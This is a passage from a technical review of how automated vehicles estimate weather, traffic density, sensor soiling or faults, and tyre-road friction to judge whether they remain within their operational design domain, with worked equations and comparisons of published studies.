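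The method may also work poorly in thinner fog, where many ODD limits would lie. Between 0.5 and 3 m, a $\beta$ of 0.21 weakens the echo by about 65%, while a $\beta$ of 0.03, which corresponds to 100 m visibility, weakens it by only 14%. At such short distances, the echo also depends on how much the laser beam overlaps the receiver's field of view. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) includes this overlap in its lidar model and also examines how droplet size changes attenuation and backscatter.

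### Rain and snow

Most rain sensors in cars shine infrared light into the windscreen from inside, and a dry outer surface reflects most of it back to a detector. Drops let some of the light escape. According to EVKX's *Rain Sensor*, a page on a website about electric vehicles, the control unit uses this loss to set the wipers and does not measure rainfall as a weather station would. Ice, wax and dirt can disturb the reading.

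Wiper data is much better for detecting rain than for measuring it. *Windshield wipers on connected vehicles produce high-accuracy rainfall maps* compared wiper data with dashboard video and found that whether the wipers were on indicated rain more reliably than weather radar or rain gauges did. But the wipers' speed setting was generally a poor predictor of how hard it was raining.

A moving car also runs into drops that would have fallen in front of it. One of the researchers who tested optical sensors on a car-speed simulator told EARTH Magazine's *Moving cars could help gauge rainfall* that this leads to overestimates. In still air, a windscreen tilted at an angle $\theta$ from the horizontal collects water faster than a level rain gauge by a factor of

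$$\cos\theta + \frac{v}{w}\sin\theta,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $w$ the speed at which the drops fall. At 30 m/s, with a 30° windscreen and drops falling at 6 m/s, the factor is about 3.4. With fine drops falling at 2 m/s it is about 8.4, though the air flowing over the car carries some of those away. Software can correct for the car's speed, but the right correction depends on drop size, which an ordinary sensor does not measure.

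Lidar can also estimate rainfall, because raindrops produce scattered echoes and weaken those from solid objects. In *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar*, Karlsson, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained a statistical model on recordings from stationary and moving vehicles in a large rain facility. The model outputs a rainfall rate with an uncertainty. Its error was about 3.5 millimetres per hour, which is wider than the "light rain" band of PAS 1883 but small relative to the rainfall in a cloudburst. Artificial rain may also differ from natural rain, so *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes a way to judge how credible a facility's simulated rain is for perception tests.

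Software can measure snow by counting the lidar echoes from flakes. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) did this with two filters, one for isolated points and one for weak echoes. The count ranged from 142 to 4,447 points per frame in one dataset and from 764 to 19,386 in another. The paper uses these counts to sort frames by severity, and they work well for that. Converting them to a snowfall rate or to the visibility bands of PAS 1883 would require calibration for each lidar.

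### Learned weather classifiers

A neural network can also learn to recognise weather from the overall look of an image. In three recent tests, such networks scored high on images similar to those they were trained on and much lower on other images.

*Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks on 503,875 images from 227 public videos. Human annotators labelled each image for 12 attributes, such as weather type, visibility and wet ground. *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* (Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah, 2026) trained networks on general weather photographs and tested them on 1,886 street scenes in five classes: clear, rain, snow, fog and sand. *ClearVision* (Sivaraman, Adu-Gyamfi and colleagues, 2025) classified images from fixed roadside cameras in Ames, Iowa,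 as rain, snow or no precipitation.

| Test | Familiar material | Unfamiliar or dark material | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouattara and colleagues, weather type | F1 score of 0.96–0.99 | 0.76–0.82 on the hardest outside dataset | Not tested |
| Maghsoumi and colleagues, average accuracy over five classes | 94–95% | 58–74% on street scenes | 79–85% |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, accuracy over three classes | 97% by day | 63% at night | 82–86% at night |

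The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. Ouattara and colleagues took training and test images from the same videos, so the networks had trained on other frames of the same streets in the same weather. The scores on outside datasets better indicate how the networks would perform in a new city. The networks need little computing power. Two of them processed 25 to 30 images per second on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer.

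Maghsoumi and colleagues adapt their networks by showing them unlabelled street scenes and training them to produce similar internal features for both kinds of photograph. After adaptation, the four networks detected 96% to 100% of the foggy scenes. But they labelled only 50% to 64% of the clear scenes as clear, so a domain monitor using one of them would report bad weather in more than a third of clear scenes. The adapted results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used accuracy on the labelled street scenes to decide when to stop training.

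Sivaraman and colleagues used a second network to make night images look like daylight ones before classifying them. This helped considerably, but the best version still misclassified about one night image in seven. Before the conversion, the main classifier's overall accuracy was 96.55%, very close to its daytime accuracy, so night images must have counted for very little in that average. Fixed cameras also have an easier task than a car's cameras because their background stays the same.

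These classifiers also output bands instead of numbers. The data from Ouattara and colleagues has four visibility labels ("very low", "low", "medium" and "good"), and a car cannot calculate a stopping distance from them. Estimating visibility in finer steps from an image is harder. In aviation, *AIR-VIEW* (2025) cites a comparison of standard image networks in which the best reached 52% accuracy. Aviation weather stations instead measure the loss of light with dedicated instruments.

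### Measuring the weather or measuring detection range

Detection range is the distance at which a particular system reliably detects a particular object. It depends on the state of the air, which meteorological range describes, but also on the object, the light, the sensors and the software. In the same fog, a camera may detect a lit truck long before a pedestrian in grey clothes, while radar may detect the truck almost as well as on a clear day.

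*Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) measures detection range directly. The researchers photographed a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a test road at distances from 4 to 250 m, first in clear daylight and then in artificial rain under three lighting conditions (daylight, night without street lamps, and night with them). The rain fell at 64 millimetres per hour in all three, so a limit based on rainfall alone would not distinguish between them.

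An ODD limit meant to prevent collisions needs to specify a detection range and a speed, because the stopping calculation uses detection range. For example, the limit could be "detects a pedestrian in dark clothing at 71 m when driving at 95 km/h". A limit on meteorological range can replace this only if tests show that detection range is sufficient in every condition the limit permits, including at night and for the objects that are hardest to detect.

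Detection range is hard to monitor on the road, however, because a car can confirm that it detects pedestrians at 71 m only when a pedestrian is there, whereas it can measure the weather without one. The practical approach is to measure detection range in tests across many kinds of weather and lighting. The car then estimates the weather as it drives and looks up the range it can count on, with a margin for the error in both steps.

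### Counting traffic

Traffic density is the number of vehicles on a stretch of road divided by its length,

$$\rho = \frac{N}{L}.$$

*Real-Time Traffic Density Estimation* (2026) notes that a camera does not measure $L$ directly, and uses the share of road pixels that vehicles cover instead. This suits a camera with a fixed view. From a moving car, the view keeps changing, and a nearby truck covers far more pixels than a distant one. Counting vehicles within a known distance using radar, lidar or a calibrated camera therefore makes more sense.

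Near vehicles hide far ones, which makes the count too low, and the error grows with density. As a deliberately severe example, suppose that vehicles are scattered at random along one lane, and that the first one ahead hides all the others. The expected number of vehicles that the car detects within a distance $L$ is then

$$1 - e^{-\rho L}.$$

For the next 100 m, this gives:

| True density, vehicles per km | Expected count in 100 m | Density calculated from the count |
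|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 9.9 |

As the true density rises from 20 to 50, the estimate hardly changes. Real sensors do better because they cover several lanes and can often detect part of the next vehicle, but their estimates are biased in the same direction.

Dividing the count by the length of visible road removes most of the bias. If the nearest vehicle is 20 m ahead and hides the rest, the car counts one vehicle in 20 m, or 50 per kilometre. But a single gap is a very noisy measurement. If vehicles are randomly spaced, the standard deviation of the gap is as large as its average, and it takes about 25 independent gaps to reduce the error to roughly 20%. Watching for longer may not provide independent gaps, since a car that follows the same vehicle for a minute keeps measuring much the same gap.

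To make this correction, the car must calculate which parts of the road are hidden. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) defines the hidden area as everything on the map that is neither occupied by a known object nor visible to the sensors. Without that calculation, software can mistake a hidden stretch for an empty one. *Sensor Visibility Estimation* (2022) illustrates this with a crash at a highway on-ramp that trucks hide from both the car and the roadside sensors. Fog shortens the visible stretch further, so an error in estimating visibility also causes an error in estimating traffic density.

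The danger of undercounting vehicles depends on whether the ODD sets a minimum or a maximum traffic density. DRIVE PILOT works only in medium to dense traffic, so an undercount makes the system unavailable when it could have driven. If an ODD sets a maximum density, an undercount means the system fails to detect that it has left its ODD, and the largest undercounts come in the heaviest traffic. Speed can help because traffic usually slows as it gets denser. *Real-Time Traffic Density Estimation* combines its count with the average speed and the share of stopped vehicles. Slow vehicles all around a car are reasonable evidence of a queue that it cannot count, though roadworks or a tractor can also slow traffic on an otherwise empty road.

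## Telling a dirty or failing sensor from bad weather

Fog, mud on the lens or a camera fault can each produce an image with little contrast. The vehicle can wash off mud and keep driving, but a faulty camera needs repair, and fog may mean that the vehicle has left its ODD. A vehicle that confuses mud with fog could stop unnecessarily for a dirty lens, or wash a clean one and keep driving outside its ODD.

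*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) separates the cause of a degraded image from its visible effect, such as blur or noise. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and "synergistic" faults from interacting causes. Its environmental category includes both fog and mud on the lens, because both come from outside the sensor. This grouping is sensible for tracing faults, but a domain monitor has to distinguish fog from mud because cleaning the lens removes only the mud. *SoildNet* (2019) also groups them, counting fog as a type of lens soiling alongside grass, dirt and raindrops.

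### Evidence that separates the causes

Dirt stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it. Fog weakens an object's contrast according to its distance, as $e^{-\beta d}$. If $a(u)$ is the share of contrast that dirt lets through at image position $u$, an object with true contrast $C_0$ has a measured contrast of

$$C = C_0\, a(u)\, e^{-\beta d}.$$

Suppose a road sign keeps 17% of its contrast at 60 m. If fog is the cause, the sign will have about 55% of its contrast at 20 m, but if an even film of dirt is the cause, the contrast will still be 17%. A patch of mud lowers the contrast only while the sign's image is behind the patch.

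Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Self-detection of optical contamination or occlusion in vehicle vision systems*, used an early version of this test. Their software looked for regions that stayed the same from frame to frame, then checked them for blurred edges. Soboleva and Shipitko (2021), in *Raindrops on Windshield*, point out that methods that compare pixels between frames raise false alarms on straight roads, because distant scenery barely moves in the image. Their method averages the sharpness of edges over a sequence of frames and flags areas that stay blurred.

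The test used 100 sequences of ten frames, about half of them with raindrops. The method's area under the curve was 0.83, meaning that it ranked a random sequence with drops above a random one without drops 83% of the time. On 20 sequences recorded during turns, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the older pixel comparison. These tests compared sequences with drops to sequences without them. Fog also blurs distant scenery for many frames in a row, so a method like this could well mistake fog for drops.

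Fog affects every camera and lidar on the vehicle, while a splash of mud often hits only one, so comparing sensors helps distinguish the two. The patent *Method and Device for Identifying Contamination on a Protective Screen* (2023) describes a similar comparison within a single lidar, which checks whether one sector of its view receives much less background light than the rest. In lidar data, fog echoes form dense clusters near the sensor, according to *ResLPR* (2025), while *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes echoes from airborne dust as weak, scattered and short-lived. Cars with only cameras, such as recent Teslas, can't use these lidar checks.

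How quickly a sensor degrades is weaker evidence of the cause. Mud can cover a lens between frames, snow usually takes minutes to build up, and a laser may fade over months. But a car on a highway can enter a fog bank within seconds, so a sudden drop in performance does not rule out fog.

A sensor's internal readings can reveal a fault that looks like weather. *Thermal Alerts & Appendix*, from the lidar manufacturer Ouster, explains that a hot sensor reduces its laser output to protect itself. Halving the output shortens the maximum range by about 16%, and the deepest cut shortens it by about 27%. Thin fog could shorten the range by a similar amount, but an overheating sensor also sends a status flag with its data. Ouster's *Alerts and Errors* lists further checks on voltage, motor speed and internal communication. For many warnings, including one that high temperature may have reduced range,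 the sensor takes no action itself, so the vehicle's software has to read the warning and respond.

A vehicle can test for dirt by cleaning the sensor, which leaves the other possible causes unchanged. If the image improves after a wash, dirt was probably the cause. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) describes a system from the supplier Valeo that sprays warm water on the camera to clear ice. Some systems also blow off the remaining water with air.

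These signatures are typical, and real cases can differ:

| Cause | Pattern in the data | Sensors affected | Onset | After a wash | Status readings | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loss grows with distance | All cameras and lidars, radar very little | Seconds to minutes | No change | Normal | Leave the domain if visibility is below the limit |
| Mud | Fixed patch | Often one | Instant | Usually restored | Normal, or a blockage warning | Clean |
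| Water drops | Blurred spots that stay or creep | Exposed cameras and lidars | Seconds | Restored until more drops land | Normal | Clean and check the rain limit |
| Snow or ice on the sensor | Spreading patch | Several, especially at the front | Minutes | Restored briefly | Normal, or a blockage warning | Clean, and leave the domain if snowfall exceeds the limit |
| Low sun on a dusty lens | Bright veil towards the sun | Cameras facing the sun | Instant, often on a turn | Improved | Normal | Clean |
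| Overheated lidar | Shorter range in every direction | One | Minutes | No change | High temperature, reduced laser output | Restrict driving until it cools |
| Dead pixels or failed laser | Fixed dots, lines or gaps | One | Often instant | No change | Sometimes a fault code | Repair |
| Ageing or misalignment | Shorter range or shifted positions | One | Weeks to years | No change | Often normal | Recalibrate or repair |

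### A worked example with a wash cycle

Suppose the front camera loses contrast while a second camera and the lidar, which cover much of the same view, look normal. The vehicle then washes the front camera. The starting probabilities below are invented for a region with frequent fog, and the example assumes only one cause.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance that the other sensors look normal | Probability after comparing sensors | Chance that contrast returns after a wash | Probability if it returns | Probability if it does not |
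|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 60% | 2% | 4% | 5% | Under 1% | 11% |
| Dirt on the lens | 35% | 80% | 82% | 85% | Over 99% | 42% |
| Camera fault | 5% | 95% | 14% | 2% | Under 1% | 47% |

For dirt, Bayes' rule gives a probability after the sensor comparison of

$$\frac{0.35 \times 0.80}{0.60 \times 0.02 + 0.35 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.82.$$

Fog starts as the most likely explanation, but its probability falls to 4% because the other sensors look normal. This calculation uses a 2% chance that the second camera and the lidar would both look normal in fog. Multiplying separate chances for each sensor would treat them as independent and could exaggerate the evidence against fog, because a patch of fog too thin to affect one may also be too thin to affect the other.

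If washing a camera clears its image, the cause was very probably dirt. The 5% chance for fog covers the case where fog happens to clear during the wash. The vehicle can check for this with the second, unwashed camera, whose image would also improve if fog had cleared.

If a wash fails to clear the image, dirt and a camera fault are about equally likely. A second wash would provide less information than the first, because mud that one spray did not remove is likely to withstand another. The camera's self-test would be more useful. Washing also briefly blinds the camera. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 m during a three-second wash, so it should wash only when its other sensors cover the camera's view.

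### Learned detectors and what their tests contain

Uřičář and colleagues defined soiling detection as a machine-learning task in 2019. They collected 76,448 images from cameras around the vehicle and labelled two kinds of soiling. "Opaque" soiling hides the scene completely, while "transparent" soiling blurs or distorts it but leaves its colours recognisable. Their network classified tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and found about 99% or more of the soiled ones. But only 59% of the tiles it flagged on the front camera were actually soiled, rising to 71% on the right-hand camera. False alarms waste washing water from a tank that needs refilling. The network also often mistook motion blur for transparent soiling.

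*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates the share of each tile that each type of soiling covers, because one tile often contains several types. This gives a cleaning system more precise information about where the dirt is.

Valeo released 5,000 soiling images in its public WoodScape dataset, with four classes: clear, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that the dataset split sequences of seven or eight nearly identical frames between the training and test sets, so a network could score well by recognising a scene from training. They also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones. After they separated the sequences properly, their best networks labelled about 94% of pixels correctly. Much of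 the difficulty is in telling transparent from semi-transparent soiling, so the score for finding dirt of any kind may be higher.

Changing the camera's position also reduces accuracy. Bauer (2023), in *A Feature-based Approach for the Recognition of Image Quality Degradation*, trained a simpler classifier on WoodScape images from the front and rear cameras and tested it on images from all four cameras. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.8%, and SoilingNet's fell from 98.8% to 84.0% in the same comparison.

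High scores on these tests say little about telling dirt from fog, because most of the tests have no weather classes:

| Test | Data | Classes | Result | Weather as a separate class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uřičář and colleagues | 76,448 camera images | Opaque, transparent | 59–71% of flagged tiles correct | No |
| Bauer | 1,606 camera images | Clean, soiled, blur, glare, noise, underexposed | 96.5% accuracy | No |
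| Beránek and colleagues | 5,000 camera images | Clear and three degrees of soiling | About 94% accuracy | No |

*VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what a domain monitor needs. Its network checks images for bad weather, a blocked lens and permanent camera faults, and can report several at once. The version the researchers chose reached 96.7% accuracy, but this is an average, so it does not show how often the network confuses fog with dirt. The training images came partly from public driving datasets and partly from faults the researchers created. If most of the fog came from the public datasets and most of the dirt from the researchers' own cameras, the network could have learned to tell the cameras apart instead of telling fog from dirt.

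Wan and colleagues also measured how lens problems affect object detection. On a scale from 0 to 1, their detector scored 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with a leaf covering part of it. The leaf, the easiest of these problems to fix, lowered the score the most, though each result rests on only 50 to 60 samples.

Tests of two lidar contamination detectors have a similar gap, because neither includes fog, rain or falling snow as a class. *TinyLid* (Jati, Molan and colleagues, 2024) trained a small network on 10,607 lidar scans in seven classes: no cover, clean cover, dirt, dew, oil, water and foam. The network runs in 2.6 milliseconds on a low-power chip that could fit near the sensor. Its scans come from the experiments in *Contaminations on lidar sensor covers*, in which a stationary lidar faced a flat target about 8.5 m away. *LiDAR Contamination Recognition Based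 on Optimized PointNet* (Wei, Quo and colleagues, 2025) instead used recordings from city roads and reported over 99% accuracy in telling a clean window from mud and leaves.

Some lidars have a simpler check built in. A fault table in *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), a paper on attacks against lidar, describes a lidar that reports a blocked window when dirt, frost or ice covers more than 30% of it on three checks in a row. The warning clears after five cycles without the fault. Requiring three checks in a row prevents a passing splash from triggering an alarm, but the size of the blocked area is a poor guide to danger. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) placed simulated dirt and glare either over a pedestrian or vehicle in the car's path or elsewhere in the image. Covering the hazard changed the planned route or speed of the driving models they tested, while the same patch elsewhere had little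 effect.

Radar blockage is harder to assess because researchers have documented radar hardware faults less than those of other sensors, as Possenti and colleagues note. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that a film of water on the radar's cover can bend the beam, while a layer of ice has no effect. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), a radar recorded the fewest points from a test car in heavy rain, possibly because of water on the radar's cover. A drop in radar points during rain can therefore come from rain in the air, water on the cover or both.

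Better tests would combine dirt and weather in the same recording and label each separately. Possenti and colleagues have released software that could help. It has 94 routines for adding artificial faults to camera, lidar and radar data, and it labels the cause and severity in each frame. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) already simulates rain and lens dirt together, but it tests whether a vehicle can still work out its position, not whether it can identify the cause.

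### When dirt and weather come together

In snowfall, the weather is often bad and the sensor dirty at the same time. Heavy snow can block a vehicle's sensors within three minutes, according to *RADIATE* (2020), a dataset of drives in bad weather. In *K-Radar* (2022), another driving dataset, a thick layer of snow built up on the front of the lidar after five minutes of driving in heavy snow, and the lidar lost some objects ahead. In light snow, little or none stuck to the lidar, and it could still detect the objects. This suggests that snow on the sensor caused much of the loss. Sleet can have the same effect because it freezes onto a cold sensor.

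Comparing sensors is less useful in snow, which can cover all the forward-facing ones at about the same time. Washing them still helps, but a clear image afterwards does not mean that the weather is within the ODD. The time until the next blockage is more informative. If the sensors need washing every three minutes, heavy snowfall is a likely explanation, and the washer tank will soon be empty.

Checking for a fixed pattern in the image is less reliable when the dirt on the lens is water. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that mud dries in place while water and foam move across the lens. A drop can be so transparent that the changing scene shows through it, so methods that look for unchanging pixels fail. Drops may remain after the rain has stopped, so they are better evidence of recent rain than of current rain.

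Low sun can make an almost invisible layer of dust look like fog, because the dust scatters sunlight across the image. The effect appears when the car turns towards the sun and fades in the shadow of a bridge, whereas fog remains. The vehicle can calculate the sun's direction from the time, its position and its heading, then check whether the effect changes with that direction. It can also compare the image with one from a camera facing away from the sun.

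### Slow changes and faults without a warning

Some monitors check an image against an earlier clean one. Guo and Song's software flags parts of the image that have become saturated or lost texture since the last clean frame. In simulations, it flagged about 67% of the frame in fog and 33% under lens dirt. The comparison fails in lasting fog because the earlier image is foggy too.

A lens that is already dirty when the car starts causes the same problem. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), a paper on camera tampering, addresses this by rejecting very dark or featureless frames at start-up, but a thin film of dirt could still pass that check and become part of the reference.

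Slow drift is even harder to detect. A lidar's laser can weaken with age, and heat or vibration can shift a sensor's alignment, while the electronics still work normally and pass every self-test. Suppose a lidar loses 0.1% of its range each day. A monitor that updates its reference daily and alerts at a 5% drop would never go off, even though the lidar would lose about 31% of its range in a year. Wan and colleagues put cameras through a standard ageing test with repeated heating and cooling and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or alignment, so they designed their monitor for abrupt faults. Their result does not cover lidar lasers or every kind of wear on the road.

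Software can also hide a fault. Ouster's *Troubleshooting* includes a safety notice from May 2024 about firmware that deleted valid lidar points within 6 m when the sensor window was dirty or partly blocked, but left points farther away unaffected. A monitor that checked for missing distant points, as in fog, would not have detected that nearby obstacles were missing from the data. Ouster fixed the problem in a later version.

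To detect slow changes, the vehicle needs a reference that does not drift with the sensor. For example, it could measure the strength of the lidar echo from the same road sign at the same distance on clear days and compare the measurements over months. The sign may also get dirty or fade, so the comparison should use many signs and, ideally, measurements from other vehicles.

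## Estimating tyre-road friction

Even clean, working cameras and lidars do not measure how slippery the road is. An ODD may exclude ice or require a minimum level of grip. To check such a limit, the vehicle has to estimate the maximum force its tyres could get from the road. Ordinary driving uses only a small part of that force, and the unused part barely affects the vehicle's measurements.

### Slip, load and the force-slip curve

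The normal load, $F_z$, is the vertical force pressing a tyre onto the road. The used friction is $F/F_z$, where $F$ is the horizontal force on the tyre from braking, accelerating or steering. The available friction, or friction coefficient, $\mu$, is the largest value this ratio can reach. It is roughly 1 on dry asphalt, 0.5 to 0.8 on wet asphalt, 0.2 to 0.3 on packed snow and 0.1 on slippery ice. If a car brakes at 1 m/s², with the braking force on each wheel proportional to its load, the used friction is about 0.1, which is a tenth of the available friction on dry asphalt and all of it on slippery ice.

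A tyre produces horizontal force only when its rubber deforms, so a braked wheel turns slightly slower than the car's speed implies. The difference is the slip,

$$\sigma = \frac{v - \omega R}{\omega R},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\omega$ the wheel's rotational speed and $R$ its rolling radius. A graph of force against slip rises steeply at first, then bends and levels off at $\mu F_z$.

The brush model explains this shape by treating the tread as a row of rubber bristles. Each bristle touches the road at the front of the contact patch and bends further as it moves towards the back. It grips until the bending force exceeds what friction allows at that point, and then it slides. The pressure is lowest at the ends of the patch, so sliding starts at the back and spreads forward as slip increases. Svendenius and Wittenmark (2003), in *Review of Wheel Modeling and Friction Estimation*,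 add up the forces along the patch. In a more compact form, their result is

$$F = \mu F_z\left[1-(1-z)^3\right], \qquad z = \frac{C\sigma}{3\mu F_z},$$

until $z$ reaches 1, after which $F = \mu F_z$. The stiffness $C$ is the slope of the curve at zero slip, and $z$ turns out to be the share of the contact patch that is sliding. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$F = C\sigma\left(1 - z + \frac{z^2}{3}\right).$$

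A gripping bristle produces a force that depends on how far it bends, so only sliding bristles provide information about friction. When almost none slide, $z$ is close to zero and the force is $C\sigma$, which does not contain $\mu$.

The brush model is a simplification. Real tyres often lose some force once they slide completely, and the two-parameter version fits measurements on asphalt much better than those on snow. In *Experimental Validation of the Brush Tire Model*, Svendenius, Gäfvert and colleagues (2009) compared the model with measurements of summer, winter and studded tyres on asphalt, basalt, snow and ice to study whether it could be used to estimate friction.

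### Why gentle driving reveals so little

To find out how strongly the force depends on $\mu$, hold the slip fixed and differentiate. Since $z$ is inversely proportional to $\mu$, its derivative is $-z/\mu$, and

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mu} = F_z\left(3z - 3z^2 + z^3\right) - F_z\,z\left(3 - 6z + 3z^2\right) = F_z\, z^2(3-2z).$$

For small $z$ the derivative is close to $3F_z z^2$, so halving the sliding share cuts it to about a quarter. Dividing the force noise by the derivative gives the approximate error in $\mu$. The table assumes force noise of 1% of $F_z$, perfectly measured slip and exactly known stiffness.

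| Share of available grip in use | Share of contact patch sliding | Error in $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 2.9 |
| 30% | 11% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.09 |
| 70% | 33% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 54% | 0.02 |

An error of 2.9 is about three times the range from ice to dry asphalt, so a reading at 10% of the grip is almost useless for estimating $\mu$. Reducing the error to 0.1 by averaging would take about 820 independent readings, and the surface may change before the car has collected them. Averaging also does not remove any error in the stiffness $C$. On a dry road at 10% of the grip, a 5% error in $C$ alone shifts the estimate of $\mu$ by about 1.4.

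At a steady speed, wheel speeds differ very little between dry asphalt and ice. Suppose the driven tyres have a stiffness of 20 times their load and need a force of 5% of that load to overcome drag, which is typical at about 90 km/h. According to the brush model, they slip by 0.25% on dry asphalt and 0.31% on ice with $\mu = 0.1$, although on the ice they are already using half the available grip. An error of less than 0.2 mm in a rolling radius of 320 mm would account for the difference. A tyre that is 18% less stiff would also slip by 0.31% on dry asphalt.

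A friction estimate that keeps updating during gentle driving therefore tends to drift. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) compared several estimators in simulation, using noisy versions of common car signals such as wheel speed, acceleration and satellite position. Plain Kalman filters, which update a running estimate with each new measurement, had average errors in $\mu$ of 0.26 to 0.29. Versions that ignored the tyre forces whenever slip was too small to be informative had average errors of 0.10 to 0.14.

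The filters' stated uncertainty matters as much as their error because a domain monitor relies on it. An interval of one standard deviation should contain the true value about 68% of the time. The plain filters' intervals contained it only 8% to 38% of the time, so their stated uncertainty was much too small. The adaptive versions reached 88% to 90%, which means their intervals were somewhat too wide.

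Ojala's own method estimates friction from a recording after the drive. It uses only moments of high slip and fits a smooth friction profile along the route, with an average error of 0.05. The estimate comes too late for the car that made the recording, but it could help vehicles that follow. Ojala tested the method in simulation, with deliberately hard acceleration, braking and steering on a perfectly flat road, and expects worse results from natural driving.

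### Does the initial slope reveal the peak?

If the stiffness $C$ changed predictably with the surface, a car could estimate peak friction without approaching it. Gustafsson (1997), in *Slip-Based Tire Road Friction Estimation*, used this idea to build an estimator that works in normal driving with a modern car's standard sensors. He derived the relation between stiffness and maximum friction from extensive field trials in a Volvo 850. As Svendenius and Wittenmark describe it, the software fits a straight line to force and slip, allows for a small offset from the rolling radius, and adapts faster when it detects a sudden change. By also measuring how much the wheel signal varies, it can distinguish asphalt, gravel, snow and ice.

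In the brush model, the initial slope of the force-slip curve does not depend on $\mu$, so Gustafsson's method should fail. Svendenius and Wittenmark point out this contradiction and say that no physical model supports his assumption, but they report that the method seems to work well in practice. One plausible explanation is that gravel and snow give way under the tyre, which lowers the slope. This effect would not help much in detecting a thin layer of hard ice on asphalt.

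Some experiments support the idea. *Estimation of the Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient* (2003) used short braking manoeuvres of up to 3.9 m/s² to classify roads as dry, with $\mu$ near 1, or lubricated, with $\mu$ near 0.6. It misclassified 20% of them, which the paper attributes to measurement noise. Braking at 3.9 m/s² uses about 40% of the grip on the dry surface and two thirds on the lubricated one, so the hardest braking went well beyond gentle driving. *Experimental Slip-based Road Condition Estimation*, a student project with a Lincoln Town Car, distinguished dry from wet asphalt with a 16% error probability, and only when the road was newly wet.

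*Friction estimation on highway vehicles using longitudinal measurements* reports more encouraging results for a system that uses differential GPS, a more precise form of satellite positioning, to distinguish friction levels reliably and detect abrupt changes. But the system works over a wide range of slip, including high slip, so its success does not show that friction can be estimated from low slip alone.

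The strongest evidence against the method is that the tyre's own condition affects the slope. Carlson and Gerdes (2005), in *Consistent nonlinear estimation of longitudinal tire stiffness and effective radius*, measured the low-slip stiffness of a summer tyre and a winter tyre. Inflation pressure, tread depth, load and temperature all strongly affected it, while going from dry to wet asphalt had the smallest effect of the factors tested. Lex (2015), in *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation*, cites earlier work in which very different friction peaks occurred with the same initial slope. Andrieux, Vandanjon and colleagues (2010), in *New results on the relation between tyre-road longitudinal stiffness*, tested the relation between slope and friction on a track with many pavement textures, and Ojala cites their paper when warning that the two are not always correlated.

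These findings are easier to reconcile if the slope is used to detect changes in the road surface. Tread depth and load stay almost constant over a few seconds, so an abrupt fall in the slope probably comes from the road. The absolute value of the slope is much weaker evidence. A car that starts its trip on a slippery surface has no earlier slope to compare with, and a cold, worn or underinflated tyre can alter the slope from one day to the next much as a change of surface would.

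### Testing the road with the brakes

A vehicle can also deliberately use more grip. In *Identification of tyre characteristics using active force excitation*, Albinsson, Bruzelius and Jacobson drive one axle forward while braking the other, so that the tyres produce large forces while the car's motion hardly changes. Simulations and experiments showed that this method can estimate the current friction. Because it doesn't measure the car's speed directly, it is sensitive to noise in the wheel-speed signal. *Torque Sensing for Vehicle State Estimation*, a summary from Sweden's innovation agency Vinnova, reports that such tests need not affect ride comfort.

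The tyre force needed to estimate friction depends on the surface and the tyre. Albinsson, Bruzelius and Jacobson (2017), in *Friction utilization for tyre-road friction estimation on snow*, tested 76 tyres because earlier samples were too small for general conclusions. Albinsson, Bruzelius and Hjort (2018), in *Required Friction Utilization for Friction Estimation on Wet Asphalt*, studied the same question on salted wet asphalt near freezing. Both papers start from the premise that an accurate estimate normally requires large tyre forces. In a drum test that Svendenius and Wittenmark describe, the brush-model calculation worked well on a dry surface from about 5% slip upward. With the stiffness assumed earlier, 5% slip corresponds to about 70% of the available grip.

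The tyre model can also be wrong. Svendenius and Wittenmark (2003) explain in *Brush Tire Model with increased Flexibility* that if the real force-slip curve bends differently from the model's, the estimate is biased and the vehicle has to brake harder before the estimate is reliable. They add a calibration factor that makes the model's curve more or less convex. This factor is hard to choose for an unknown surface because the curve's shape changes between asphalt and snow.

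A domain monitor often needs to check only that $\mu$ meets the ODD's minimum, not estimate its exact value. If the minimum is 0.3, braking at about 3 m/s² on a level road shows directly that the tyres can supply it, apart from a small correction for air drag, whether the true value is 0.5 or 1. If slip starts rising quickly before the car reaches 3 m/s², the test stops early and the road does not meet the requirement.

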